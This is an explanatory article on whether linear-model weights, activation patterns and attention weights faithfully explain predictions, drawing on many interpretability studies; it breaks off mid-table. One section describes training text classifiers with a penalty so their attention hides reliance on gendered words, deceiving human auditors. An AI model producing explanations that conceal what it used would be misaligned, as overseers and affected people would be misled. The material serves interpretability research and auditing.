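# Does looking inside a model reliably explain its predictions?

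## What would make an explanation read from a model's internals reliable?

A machine-learning model is a function, fitted to data, that turns an input such as an X-ray image or a loan application into a prediction such as "cancer" or "will default". Most modern models use so many numbers that nobody can follow the whole calculation, so explainability researchers look for ways to tell people why a model made a given prediction. They get some explanations from outside the model, by changing the input and recording what happens to the output, or by fitting a simpler model that imitates the original. They read others from the model's own parts, such as the weight a linear model gives each input, the number an attention layer gives each word, or the named concepts some networks compute before reaching an answer. Whether these parts explain a prediction more reliably than outside methods do depends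 on what they contribute to the computation. That can be hard to tell even though they belong to the model that made the prediction, and a small network is enough to show why.

### Weights, activations and predictions

A neural network consists of units. In the standard definition, as in Stanford's *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, a unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a non-linear function. The result is the unit's activation. ReLU, a common non-linear function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. After training, the weights and biases stay the same for every input. Activations change with each input, so people also call them the model's internal states. The activation at the end of the network is the prediction.

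Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, built a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a whole number x and outputs 1 if x is 5 and 0 if it is anything else. The first layer computes ReLU(x − 4), ReLU(x − 5) and ReLU(x − 6). The next layer has two units, here called A and B:

- A = ReLU(ReLU(x − 4) − ReLU(x − 5)), which is 1 if x is greater than 4 and 0 otherwise
- B = ReLU(ReLU(x − 5) − ReLU(x − 6)), which is 1 if x is greater than 5 and 0 otherwise

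The prediction is ReLU(A − B). All the weights are 1 or −1, and the biases are −4, −5 and −6 in the first layer and zero in later layers.

| Input x | ReLU(x − 4) | ReLU(x − 5) | ReLU(x − 6) | A | B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an activation to see how the output changes. When x is 6, forcing B to 0 flips the prediction from 0 to 1, so the prediction depended on B for this input. The same intervention doesn't change the prediction when x is 5, because B is already 0.

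The table also shows how an activation can carry information that the prediction does not depend on. ReLU(x − 4) is 2 when x is 6 and 3 when x is 7, so anyone could recover the exact input from that activation. The rest of the network discards the difference, so A is 1 and the prediction is 0 in both cases. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, urge researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

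Zhang and colleagues chose every weight in this example themselves, so there is no mystery about how it works. Normally, training sets the weights. The problem, according to Barez and colleagues, is that people then specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. In testable terms, a faithful explanation correctly states what the prediction depended on.

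They give a fictional case in which the two differ. A language model classifies texts, and a second system marks the words that supposedly mattered. The second system marks random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the markings than without them, because sensible-looking markings indicate a correct answer. Yet every marking is false, since the system chose what to mark at random. The case also shows that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness as a separate quality.

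Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, because a person who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. They also argue that the test should not rely on human-provided correct answers, because an explanation has to work for the model's mistakes too. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing to give that judge.

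Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful method. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information, and for some inputs the two will differ. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is, so that users can judge whether it is faithful enough for one task or one kind of input even if it fails elsewhere. This is a sensible standard for reliability, although their argument applies only when the explanation is simpler than the model, since an explanation that consists of the whole model loses no information.

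### What the model used, and what determines the label

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) uses a hypothetical set of X-rays from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre to show how a model can be right for a bad reason. The cancer centre stamps the time in the corner of each image, and most of the cancer cases come from there, so a model can score well by detecting the timestamp instead of the medical signs a doctor would use. If a model does this, a heat map that highlights a tumour would look right to the doctor but misrepresent what the prediction depended on.

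"Which features matter?" can mean which features determine the label in the data, or which features this particular model used. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show how much the two answers can differ even for a simple model. They trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Then they divided the credit for each prediction with Shapley values, a method that averages how much the prediction changes when each feature is added, over every possible order of adding them. One version of the method breaks the correlations between features, as an intervention would, and it gave body mass index no credit. Another version keeps the correlations, and it gave body mass index credit because body mass index is correlated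 with features the model did use.

Chen and colleagues do not regard the second result as a mistake. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model used. The version that breaks correlations served that purpose better, because changing the features it ranked highest cut the predicted risk of default far more. A biologist searching for the genes behind a drug response cares little about any one model. When Chen and colleagues made 40 genes out of 1,000 determine a simulated drug response, the version that keeps correlations found more of the 40. The problem arises when someone asks about the model, which is all that faithfulness concerns, and gets an answer about the data.

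A researcher who creates synthetic data writes the rule that produces the labels, and so knows which features determine them. But a model can learn the task perfectly without using all of those features, so the rule may not correctly explain the model's predictions. Zhang and colleagues showed this by training a network on two images, one per class. One image held a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the edge; the other held a round object in each place. The network classified both images correctly. When they tested it on the objects separately, it was still 100% accurate on the edge objects, but only 50% accurate on the central objects, which is no better than chance. The network had ignored the central objects, although the researchers had designed them as half of the correct answer.

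The experiment used only two images, so it can't show how often this happens. But it does show that even when a network is perfectly accurate on data with a known rule, we can't tell from its accuracy which information it used. Many models can be equally accurate while using different information, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect.

Researchers have three ways to make an explanation reliable. The most direct is to set the network's weights by hand, as in the network that detects the number 5. Researchers then know for certain how that network works, but it isn't a trained network.

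Zhou and colleagues alter the data so that a model can be accurate only by using a feature they planted. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add a feature, such as a watermark, that matches the new labels. A model that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. When r is 0.5, that limit is 50%, so any model that scores well above it must be using the watermark. They trained 100 networks this way on photographs of similar-looking birds, with watermarks, blurring and other alterations, and 70% of the runs passed 95% accuracy. Explanations should then have given nearly all the credit to the altered region, but none of the five methods they tried for marking important pixels did so consistently. When the region covered 40% of the image, the best method gave it 69% of the credit on average,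 compared with 40% if credit were assigned at random. High accuracy in this test establishes where in the image the information lies, but not how the model uses it. For instance, a network can base its answer on the absence of a watermark.

The remaining option is to intervene on the trained model. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, define the importance of a component S of an input x as

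importance of S = f(x) − f(x without S),

where f is the model's output. They choose this measure because it follows the model's behaviour even when the model has learned a spurious correlation. In an ordinary photograph, removing a wing means painting something else in its place, and the paint may itself disturb the output. In synthetic images a researcher can remove the wing cleanly. Even a clean removal can mislead, as Zhou and colleagues point out. If a model answers yes when either of two features is present, and both are, then taking away one changes nothing, and the measure gives no credit to a feature that was enough for the answer.

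### Explaining a model afterwards, or building one that people can read

Most of the methods so far explain a model from outside, after training. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this is the wrong approach for decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment. She defines an explanation as a separate model that imitates the original, and writes that such explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original completely, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell when.

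Even an explanation that matched every prediction could be wrong about how the model made them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so a second model that used race instead could reproduce most of its predictions. Anyone who used the second model as an explanation would tell a defendant that the first predicted his rearrest because he is black, though it never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this error when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, and concluded that the score depended on race. She does not establish that COMPAS ignores race. Its formula is secret, which is part of her complaint.

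Rudin's alternative is a model simple or constrained enough for people to read. Such models, she writes, provide their own explanations, "which are faithful to what the model actually computes", because the explanation is the computation itself. Her main example has three rules. It predicts arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or if the person has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors as input. Rudin denies that readable models must be less accurate, at least where the features already mean something to people. She expects readable models to exist because, if the data allow many accurate models (the Rashomon effect), some of them are probably simple. But when many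 different models are accurate, no one can infer from a model's accuracy how it makes its predictions.

Rudin's argument is convincing for the three rules, because a reader can see every step between the input and the prediction. Her example from computer vision, a neural network that identifies bird species, is less clear. The network compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. Rudin calls these explanations "the actual computations of the model", which is true of the final sum. But a deep network computes the similarities, and its layers are no easier to read than those of an ordinary deep network. A person who sees two matching heads will assume that the shape of the head produced the score, when it might have been the colour or the leaves behind the bird.

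Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as any other explanation. They cite attention weights, the numbers that set how much each part of an input contributes to a weighted average inside a model. Researchers had treated these weights as readable by design until experiments cast doubt on that view.

The disagreement is over whether, when a model is accurate and we can inspect its mechanism, what we see there is the reason for its prediction. This inference holds for a short list of rules. It is much less secure when we can read one layer of a model but can't as easily read how the model computes that layer's contents or how it uses them.

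### How researchers check their explanations

Much research rests on that inference. In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, surveyed 617 explainability papers from the 2023 to 2025 editions of three leading machine-learning conferences. Half the papers claimed to be mainly about models that are interpretable by construction. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness by experiment, but only 11% claimed to formally define interpretability or explainability. Faithfulness tests measure different things, so without a definition two papers can test the same method and reach opposite conclusions.

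These percentages are rough. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about the papers. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand, little more than one per question, and agreed with 88%. The researchers also counted what papers claimed without judging the quality of the experiments, so the share with a sound test of faithfulness could be well below 56%.

A survey of practitioners had similar results. Of 34 people who had used methods for explaining a model after training, 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Another nine respondents had worked only with interpretable models, and none reported a quantitative check of correctness. Moshkovitz and colleagues find this unsurprising, since for such models faithfulness is "given by construction". That is true of Rudin's three rules, but the survey does not describe the nine respondents'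 models in enough detail to tell whether it was true of theirs.

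## Do the weights of a linear model explain its predictions?

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Anyone with a calculator can check its predictions, so it is about as transparent as Rudin's three rules. But *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that a feature with a large weight may not be closely related to what the model predicts, even when the model is perfect. People often assume that it is. Brain researchers, for instance, train linear models to predict a mental state from recordings, then treat the sensors with large weights as the places where the brain produces that state.

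### A large weight on an uninformative feature

In their simplest example, one sensor picks up a brain signal s, which the researchers want to recover, mixed with noise d, such as a heartbeat. A second sensor picks up only the heartbeat:

- x1 = s + d
- x2 = d

Since x1 − x2 = s, a linear model with weights (1, −1) recovers the signal exactly. If s is 1 and d is 2, the sensors read 3 and 2, and the output is 1. x2 contains none of the signal, and if s and d are independent, x2 alone doesn't help predict s. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable, meaning a feature that is unrelated to the label but that a model uses to cancel noise in another feature. Because the two weights are the same size, a researcher might wrongly conclude that both sensors pick up the signal.

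A suppressor can even have a larger weight than an informative feature. In another of their examples, x1 differs on average between two mental states and x2 does not, but the noise in the two sensors is correlated. The best possible linear classifier gives x2 twice the weight of x1. The correlation with the label is 0.83 for x1, 0.04 for x2 and 0.92 for the classifier's weighted sum.

The same thing can happen in medicine. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a reading that is ordinary for a 75-year-old may be high for a 25-year-old. A model will therefore predict the disease better if it subtracts the blood pressure expected at the patient's age. If blood pressure rises with age, age gets a negative weight. A doctor who saw that weight might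 think growing older protects against the disease.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, work through a similar case with numbers. A patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, and the blood glucose reading is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates eaten + 40 if the patient has diabetes + noise.

We'd expect a glucose reading of 125 from a diabetic who skipped breakfast, but also from a healthy person who ate 100 grams of carbohydrate. So the more a patient has eaten, the less a high reading points to diabetes. Martin and Haufe computed Shapley values for this problem, using the version that keeps the correlations between features, and found that eating more carbohydrate counted as evidence against diabetes. In Chen and colleagues' example, this version worked better for a biologist who wanted to learn about the data. Yet here it assigns importance to breakfast, which is independent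 of the label, because breakfast becomes informative once the glucose reading is known. We can tell that a big breakfast doesn't prevent diabetes only because we already know how food affects blood sugar.

### Turning weights into an activation pattern

The weights show how to combine the features to get the signal. To find out which features contain the signal, Haufe and colleagues convert the weights into what they call an activation pattern:

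activation pattern = (covariance matrix of the inputs × weights) ÷ variance of the output

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The covariance matrix lists it for every pair of features, along with each feature's own variance. If s and d are independent and each has a variance of 1, then x1 has a variance of 2, x2 has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1 because they share d. Multiplying this matrix by the weights (1, −1) gives:

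- for x1: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1
- for x2: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

Each entry in the pattern is the covariance between a feature and the model's output, divided by the output's variance. The output is s, which has a variance of 1, so the division changes nothing and the pattern is (1, 0). The suppressor gets zero because it does not vary with s.

Haufe and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 measurements from 64 sensors. The signal made up only 10% of the data, and the rest was noise, mostly from a single distracting source. The activation patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true locations of the signal, while the raw weights had correlations of 0.44 to 0.76. The weights were consistently large in one corner where there was no signal, so a test of statistical significance would not have caught the mistake. Forcing most of the weights to zero,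 a common way to make a model easier to read, did not solve the problem, as the correlation was still only 0.65.

They found a similar difference in a real recording of a person resting with his eyes closed. A single electrical source in the brain could account for each of five activation patterns with a correlation of at least 0.96, but the best correlation for the corresponding weights was 0.56. Neuroscientists still use the conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for example, applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity before comparing regions.

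However, an activation pattern is not a better description of the model. Suppose a model has weights (1, 0), so it ignores x2 and outputs s + d. The formula then gives (2, 1) ÷ 2, or (1, 0.5). The pattern gives x2 half as much credit as x1 because the output and x2 both contain the heartbeat, even though the model does not use x2 and x2 is unrelated to s. Haufe and colleagues warn that leftover noise has this effect, and they suggest checking a model's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

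Even when the model is accurate, its pattern may reveal little about that particular model. For a linear model fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each feature and the label, which anyone could calculate without training a model.

### Testing explanation methods on data with suppressors

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested whether popular explanation methods assign importance to suppressors. They generated 100 datasets at each of five signal strengths, each containing 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal that determined the label appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor, unrelated to the label, appeared in the upper left and upper right. A classifier could therefore use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from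 the upper left, but nothing in the right half of the image was related to the label.

They trained linear classifiers on these images and applied more than a dozen explanation methods. They scored each method by how well it ranked the pixels related to the label above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the highest signal strength the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, but several methods scored only about 0.6. These included LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour around a single input, and permutation importance, which shuffles the values of one feature and measures how much accuracy falls. SHAP, a popular way to estimate Shapley values, did moderately well. The activation pattern and three related methods came close to a perfect score.

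Wilming and colleagues counted a pixel as important only if it was statistically related to the label, so a method lost points for highlighting the upper right corner even though the classifier did use it. The scores therefore do not show that LIME or permutation importance misdescribed the classifiers. The activation pattern was almost certain to score best because, in these data, the pixels related to the label are the ones that covary with it. The study is good evidence against using most of these methods to find which features are related to a label. Wilming and colleagues do not claim that the scores hold elsewhere, and they say it is hard to estimate how much suppressors matter in practice.

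A follow-up paper, *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023), derives formulas for how each method treats two features, one of them a suppressor. SHAP, LIME and permutation importance all give the suppressor some importance whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. So do tests that measure faithfulness by removing features. In the sensor example, the model makes no errors when it has both sensors. Without x2, its output is s + d and its mean squared error is 1. Without x1, its output is −d and the error is 2. A removal test therefore rates x2 half as important as x1. This is reasonable as a statement about what the prediction depended on, since the model does need x2.

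### Suppressors in non-linear models

The activation pattern formula works only for linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends it to non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal. The method first uses LIME or a similar technique to produce a linear model that imitates a network near one input. It then calculates how each feature covaries with the linear model's output across the training examples close to that input.

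They illustrate it with three features, x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, where the label depends on whether s1 and s2 have the same sign. The best classifier uses x3 to remove the noise d from x1 and x2. LIME and two other standard methods gave x3 substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

PatternLocal also did better than the other explanation methods on larger synthetic images, where neural networks had to recognise shapes against a noisy background. But when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was correlated, simple edge-detection filters did as well or better. These filters do not examine the network, so a method can score well on this benchmark without explaining anything about the model. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute this result to the shapes' sharp edges, and the filters failed on their examples of brain scans with artificial lesions. PatternLocal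 needs training data similar to the input, and the researchers tuned all the methods against the known correct answers, which nobody has for real data.

The older methods may at least show what a linear model used, but Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, give a reason to doubt that they do so for image networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each. In one version, a watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. The networks learned to rely on it, and their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 (0.5 is chance) when the watermark became equally common in both classes. In other versions, the watermark was equally common from the start or absent from the training images.

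Five explanation methods highlighted the watermark in all three cases. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for more than 45% of the variation in the importance they gave that area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training accounted for at most 3%. Some of that importance could reflect a real effect on the predictions, since a watermark can disturb even a network trained without watermarks. But the methods barely distinguished networks that had learned to use the watermark as a clue from those that had not.

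### When the weights are the right explanation

The weight of −1 on x2 is a faithful explanation of the sensor model, because the output falls by 1 if x2 rises by 1 and x1 stays the same. This example is consistent with Rudin's claim that a readable model provides its own faithful explanation. But it is an error to treat the weight as a fact about the label.

Haufe and colleagues are less willing to say that such a model "uses" x2, because its output is statistically independent of x2. If the patient's heartbeat gets stronger, both sensors change together and the output stays the same. The prediction changes only if someone alters the x2 reading by itself. Both descriptions are correct, but one is about changing the model's input and the other is about changing the patient.

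The weights also can't show why the model uses a feature. A model that predicts a household's savings by subtracting its spending from its income has the same weights, (1, −1), but its second feature, spending, is related to savings. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know how the features are related in the data.

An engineer predicting what will happen if the second sensor breaks needs the weights, as does a developer deleting unused features. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where the signal comes from. The activation pattern is a better guide for this, and following the weights could lead the surgeon to remove the wrong tissue. For a brain-computer interface that lets a paralysed patient communicate, accurate output matters more than interpreting either the weights or the activation pattern.

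Someone checking a hiring model for discrimination needs both. A weight on sex might mean that the model favours men, or that it is correcting for a bias in another feature, such as a test score that underrates women. In the second case, deleting sex from the model would make its predictions less fair, just as deleting x2 puts the heartbeat back into the output.

Someone who wants to change the outcome itself needs to know what causes it, and neither reading provides that. For example, a symptom may be strongly related to a genetic disease, and changing it may change a model's prediction, but treating the symptom will not cure the disease.

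This is why Haufe and colleagues want researchers to specify the question an explanation should answer before they design a method, and then to test the method on data where the answer is known. For many uses, including checking models and making scientific discoveries, they propose that a method should, at minimum, call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the label. This requirement would rule out suppressors, but it is too strict as a general rule. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin alone is associated with the label, but the two together determine it.

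Martin and Haufe accept that looking at features one at a time is not enough. They instead propose a version of Shapley values that measures a feature's importance while setting the other features by intervention rather than observing them. In the diabetes example, it gives breakfast no importance. But it requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and this generally cannot be worked out from observational data. The user therefore has to know beforehand that breakfast raises blood glucose and does not affect whether the patient is diabetic.

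## Do attention weights show why a model made its prediction?

An attention layer calculates new weights for each input, one for each word in a text, whereas a linear model uses the same weights for every input. Attention weights therefore seem well suited to explaining a single prediction. Software can shade each word by its weight, so readers can see at a glance which words got the most. In 2019, researchers began to argue about whether those words are the reasons for the prediction. Most of their experiments used recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and which transformers have since largely replaced.

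### How attention works

A typical text classifier from that debate makes a prediction in five steps:

1. An encoder turns each word into a list of numbers, called a hidden state.
2. The attention layer gives each hidden state a score. One common formula multiplies the hidden state entry by entry with a second list, called the query, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the list's length.
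3. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one.
4. The layer multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds up the results.
5. A final layer turns this weighted average into a prediction.

Steps 3 and 4 are:

attention weight of a word = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all words

weighted average = sum over all words of (attention weight × hidden state)

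The query can represent a question about the text. In a classifier it is often a list of numbers that the model learned in training.

Suppose a model must decide whether "the film was dull" is a positive review, and the four words score 0, 1, 0 and 3. The exponentials are about 1, 2.7, 1 and 20.1, so the weights are 0.04, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.81. "Dull" gets 81% of the weight and is also the word a person would pick. A reader might naturally conclude that "dull" caused the negative prediction.

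However, the weight of 0.81 belongs to the hidden state at "dull", which may also contain information about other words. A bidirectional recurrent network goes through the text in both directions and combines each word with a summary of the words it has already processed. The hidden state at "the" can therefore carry information about "dull", which comes three words later.

*Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) gives a simple way to see the consequences. If the final layer is linear, applying it to each hidden state and then averaging the results with the attention weights gives the same output as averaging the hidden states first. The table uses this to compare two imaginary models with identical attention weights. In model A, each hidden state contains information about only its own word. In model B, the encoder has spread information about "dull" to every position.

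| Word | Attention weight | Result from this hidden state alone, model A | Result from this hidden state alone, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.04 | 0 | −3.2 |
| film | 0.11 | 0 | −3.2 |
| was | 0.04 | 0 | −3.2 |
| dull | 0.81 | −4 | −3.2 |
| Weighted total | | −3.2 | −3.2 |

A total of −3.2 corresponds to a 4% probability that the review is positive. If we move all the attention to "the", model A's total becomes 0, a probability of 50%, while model B's prediction stays at 4%. Both predictions depend on the word "dull", but only model A's depends on the attention weights.

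### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019) started the debate with *Attention is not Explanation*. They argued that if attention weights faithfully explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance. They also argued that different weights should produce a different prediction, since otherwise both sets of weights would be equally plausible explanations of the same prediction.

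Jain and Wallace mainly tested bidirectional LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network. The models classified film reviews, tweets, news articles and hospital records, answered questions about short texts, and judged whether one sentence follows from another. For comparison, they also trained models that encode each word separately, like model A.

"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance to a prediction. The gradient measures how fast the prediction changes as the word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out measure is the change in the prediction when the word is deleted. The paper compared how these measures ranked the words using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For the recurrent models, the average correlation with attention ranged from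 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out, depending on the task and class. When the models encoded each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients was higher, from 0.48 to 0.84.

Jain and Wallace admit that neither gradients nor leave-one-out gives the definitively correct ranking of words by importance, and that a long text contains many unimportant words whose ranking is mostly noise. But that noise should also have lowered the correlations for the simpler models and the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. On average, those two measures agreed considerably better with each other than either did with the recurrent models' attention.

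To test their second expectation, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times without changing the hidden states. In many texts the prediction barely changed, even when one word had originally had a very large weight. For the classification tasks, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative film review, the model had put most of its attention on "waste". The search moved most of the attention to "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review was still 0.01.

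The exception was hospital records that the model classified as showing diabetes. A few words in these records are near-certain signs of the disease, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction a lot.

Tutek and Šnajder found that many real models resemble model B. When a model that separated business news from world news was correct, a single hidden state gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.89, so almost any weighted average of such states would produce the same answer. The figure was only 0.57 for hospital records of patients with anaemia, which are far longer. Shuffling the weights made little difference to the news model, lowering its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) by 3.9 points out of 100, but it lowered the anaemia model's score by 22.4 points.

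They also tried to make recurrent models behave more like model A, by penalising them in training when a hidden state differed from the numbers that represent its word. On film reviews, shuffling the weights then lowered the F1 score by 43.3 points instead of 13.4, while the penalty lowered the score with the original weights only from 88.3 to 87.1. The penalty makes predictions depend more on the weights, which is necessary for the weights to explain them. It does not establish that the largest weights are on the words the model relied on most, and Tutek and Šnajder warn that their method is not foolproof.

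### Erasing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention. They tested only whether the weights showed which hidden states were important to the rest of the network, not which original words were. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the model chose a different class. The models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the star ratings of reviews.

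Erasing the largest weight nearly always affected the output more than erasing a random one, but it rarely changed the decision. In recurrent models that applied attention to whole sentences, this changed the decision for about 9% of the Yahoo questions and 14% of the film reviews, though these models usually weighed ten or fewer sentences.

Part of the reason may be that the text is redundant, with several sentences that each show a question is about sport. An unchanged decision is then weak evidence against an explanation, as with Zhou and colleagues' two sufficient features.

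Serrano and Smith's next test deals with this better. They erased weights one after another, starting with the largest, until the decision changed. Then they did the same in the order given by gradients. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. In every model with an encoder, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. The repetition was the same for both rankings, so it can't explain the difference. In models with no encoder to mix the words, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which again suggests that much of the problem comes from hidden states that contain information from other words.

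Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" how important inputs are to a model. Their conclusion is milder than Jain and Wallace's and fits the evidence better, since the largest weights usually mattered more than random ones.

### Training a model to hide what it uses

In these experiments the researchers changed the weights of finished models, so no model had produced the misleading weights itself. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models that did. They chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the training objective:

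penalty = −λ × log(1 − total attention on the forbidden words)

The penalty is zero when the forbidden words get no attention and grows without limit as their share of the attention approaches 100%. λ sets how heavily the penalty is weighted relative to accuracy.

One task was to use short biographies to tell surgeons from other physicians. Most of the surgeons were men, and Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians to make gender an even better clue. A recurrent model was 96.4% accurate and put 50.3% of its attention on words such as "she" and "Mr". When trained with a penalty for attending to those words, it was still 96.4% accurate but put only 0.08% of its attention on them. A model trained on text without the gender words reached only 93.3%, so the penalised model was probably still using them.

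In a second task, the gender pronouns determined the label by design. A recurrent model was 63.3% accurate without the pronouns. With both the pronouns and the penalty, it was 100% accurate, even though it put less than a millionth of one per cent of its attention on the pronouns.

Hiding made one model much less accurate in one task. The models had to judge film reviews to which the researchers had added an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, and every word of the original review was forbidden. The recurrent model's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%, while BERT, a transformer, stayed at about 90%.

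Pruthi and colleagues then showed three graduate students 50 predictions from each surgeon-or-physician model, with words highlighted according to attention. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the penalised model's. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated how well the highlighting captured the reasons for the predictions at 3.00 for the ordinary model and 2.67 for the penalised one, so the false explanations were nearly as convincing as the originals. The sample was very small, but the students agreed almost perfectly.

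The models used gender in two ways that their attention weights did not reveal. When the researchers set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero after training, the recurrent model still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly in the second task, because its encoder had copied the information into the hidden states of neighbouring words. A model without an encoder couldn't do this, and its accuracy dropped to about 50%. It had instead learned to represent the pronouns with much larger numbers, which made up for their small attention weights. A weight of 0.01 on a hidden state of size 100 contributes as much to the average as a weight of 1 on a hidden state of size 1.

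Few developers would add such a penalty by accident, so we can't infer from the experiment how often ordinary attention misleads. But it shows that an auditor can't clear a model of using gender by pointing to low attention on gendered words, particularly if the model's developer has a reason to hide something.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to Jain and Wallace's experiments with alternative weights. A model learns its attention layer together with its other layers, so replacing the attention weights breaks a connection that training created. Replacements are also too easy to find. An average film review in the data has 179 words or punctuation marks, which the classifier reduces to a single number, so many different weightings will give the same number, especially if a researcher may choose new ones for every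 review. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first replaced the attention weights with equal weights and retrained the models. The F1 score fell only slightly on two news tasks, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. It fell more on the diabetes records, from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped the news tasks, writing that "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it." This is a fair criticism of those tasks as tests of attention in general. But people also look at attention weights in models that don't need them, and Jain and Wallace's warning applies there.

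Next they trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points to see how much attention varies without deliberate manipulation. The copies had similar weights on short film reviews, but their weights varied widely on records of patients without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those records are less remarkable. This weakens Jain and Wallace's evidence but doesn't make the weights more trustworthy. The weights may have varied because the copies used different information, or because the weights mattered little in all of them.

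In the third test, they took the attention weights from a trained recurrent model and fixed them inside a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights were arbitrary, they shouldn't help it. For the fourth test, they trained a complete adversarial model to match the original model's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this required one set of learned parameters to work for every text. Such models did exist. On long film reviews, one had an F1 score of 0.906, about the same as the original's 0.902, with clearly different attention. But when Wiegreffe and Pinter put the adversarial weights into the simpler network, it usually did much worse:

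| Weights in the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
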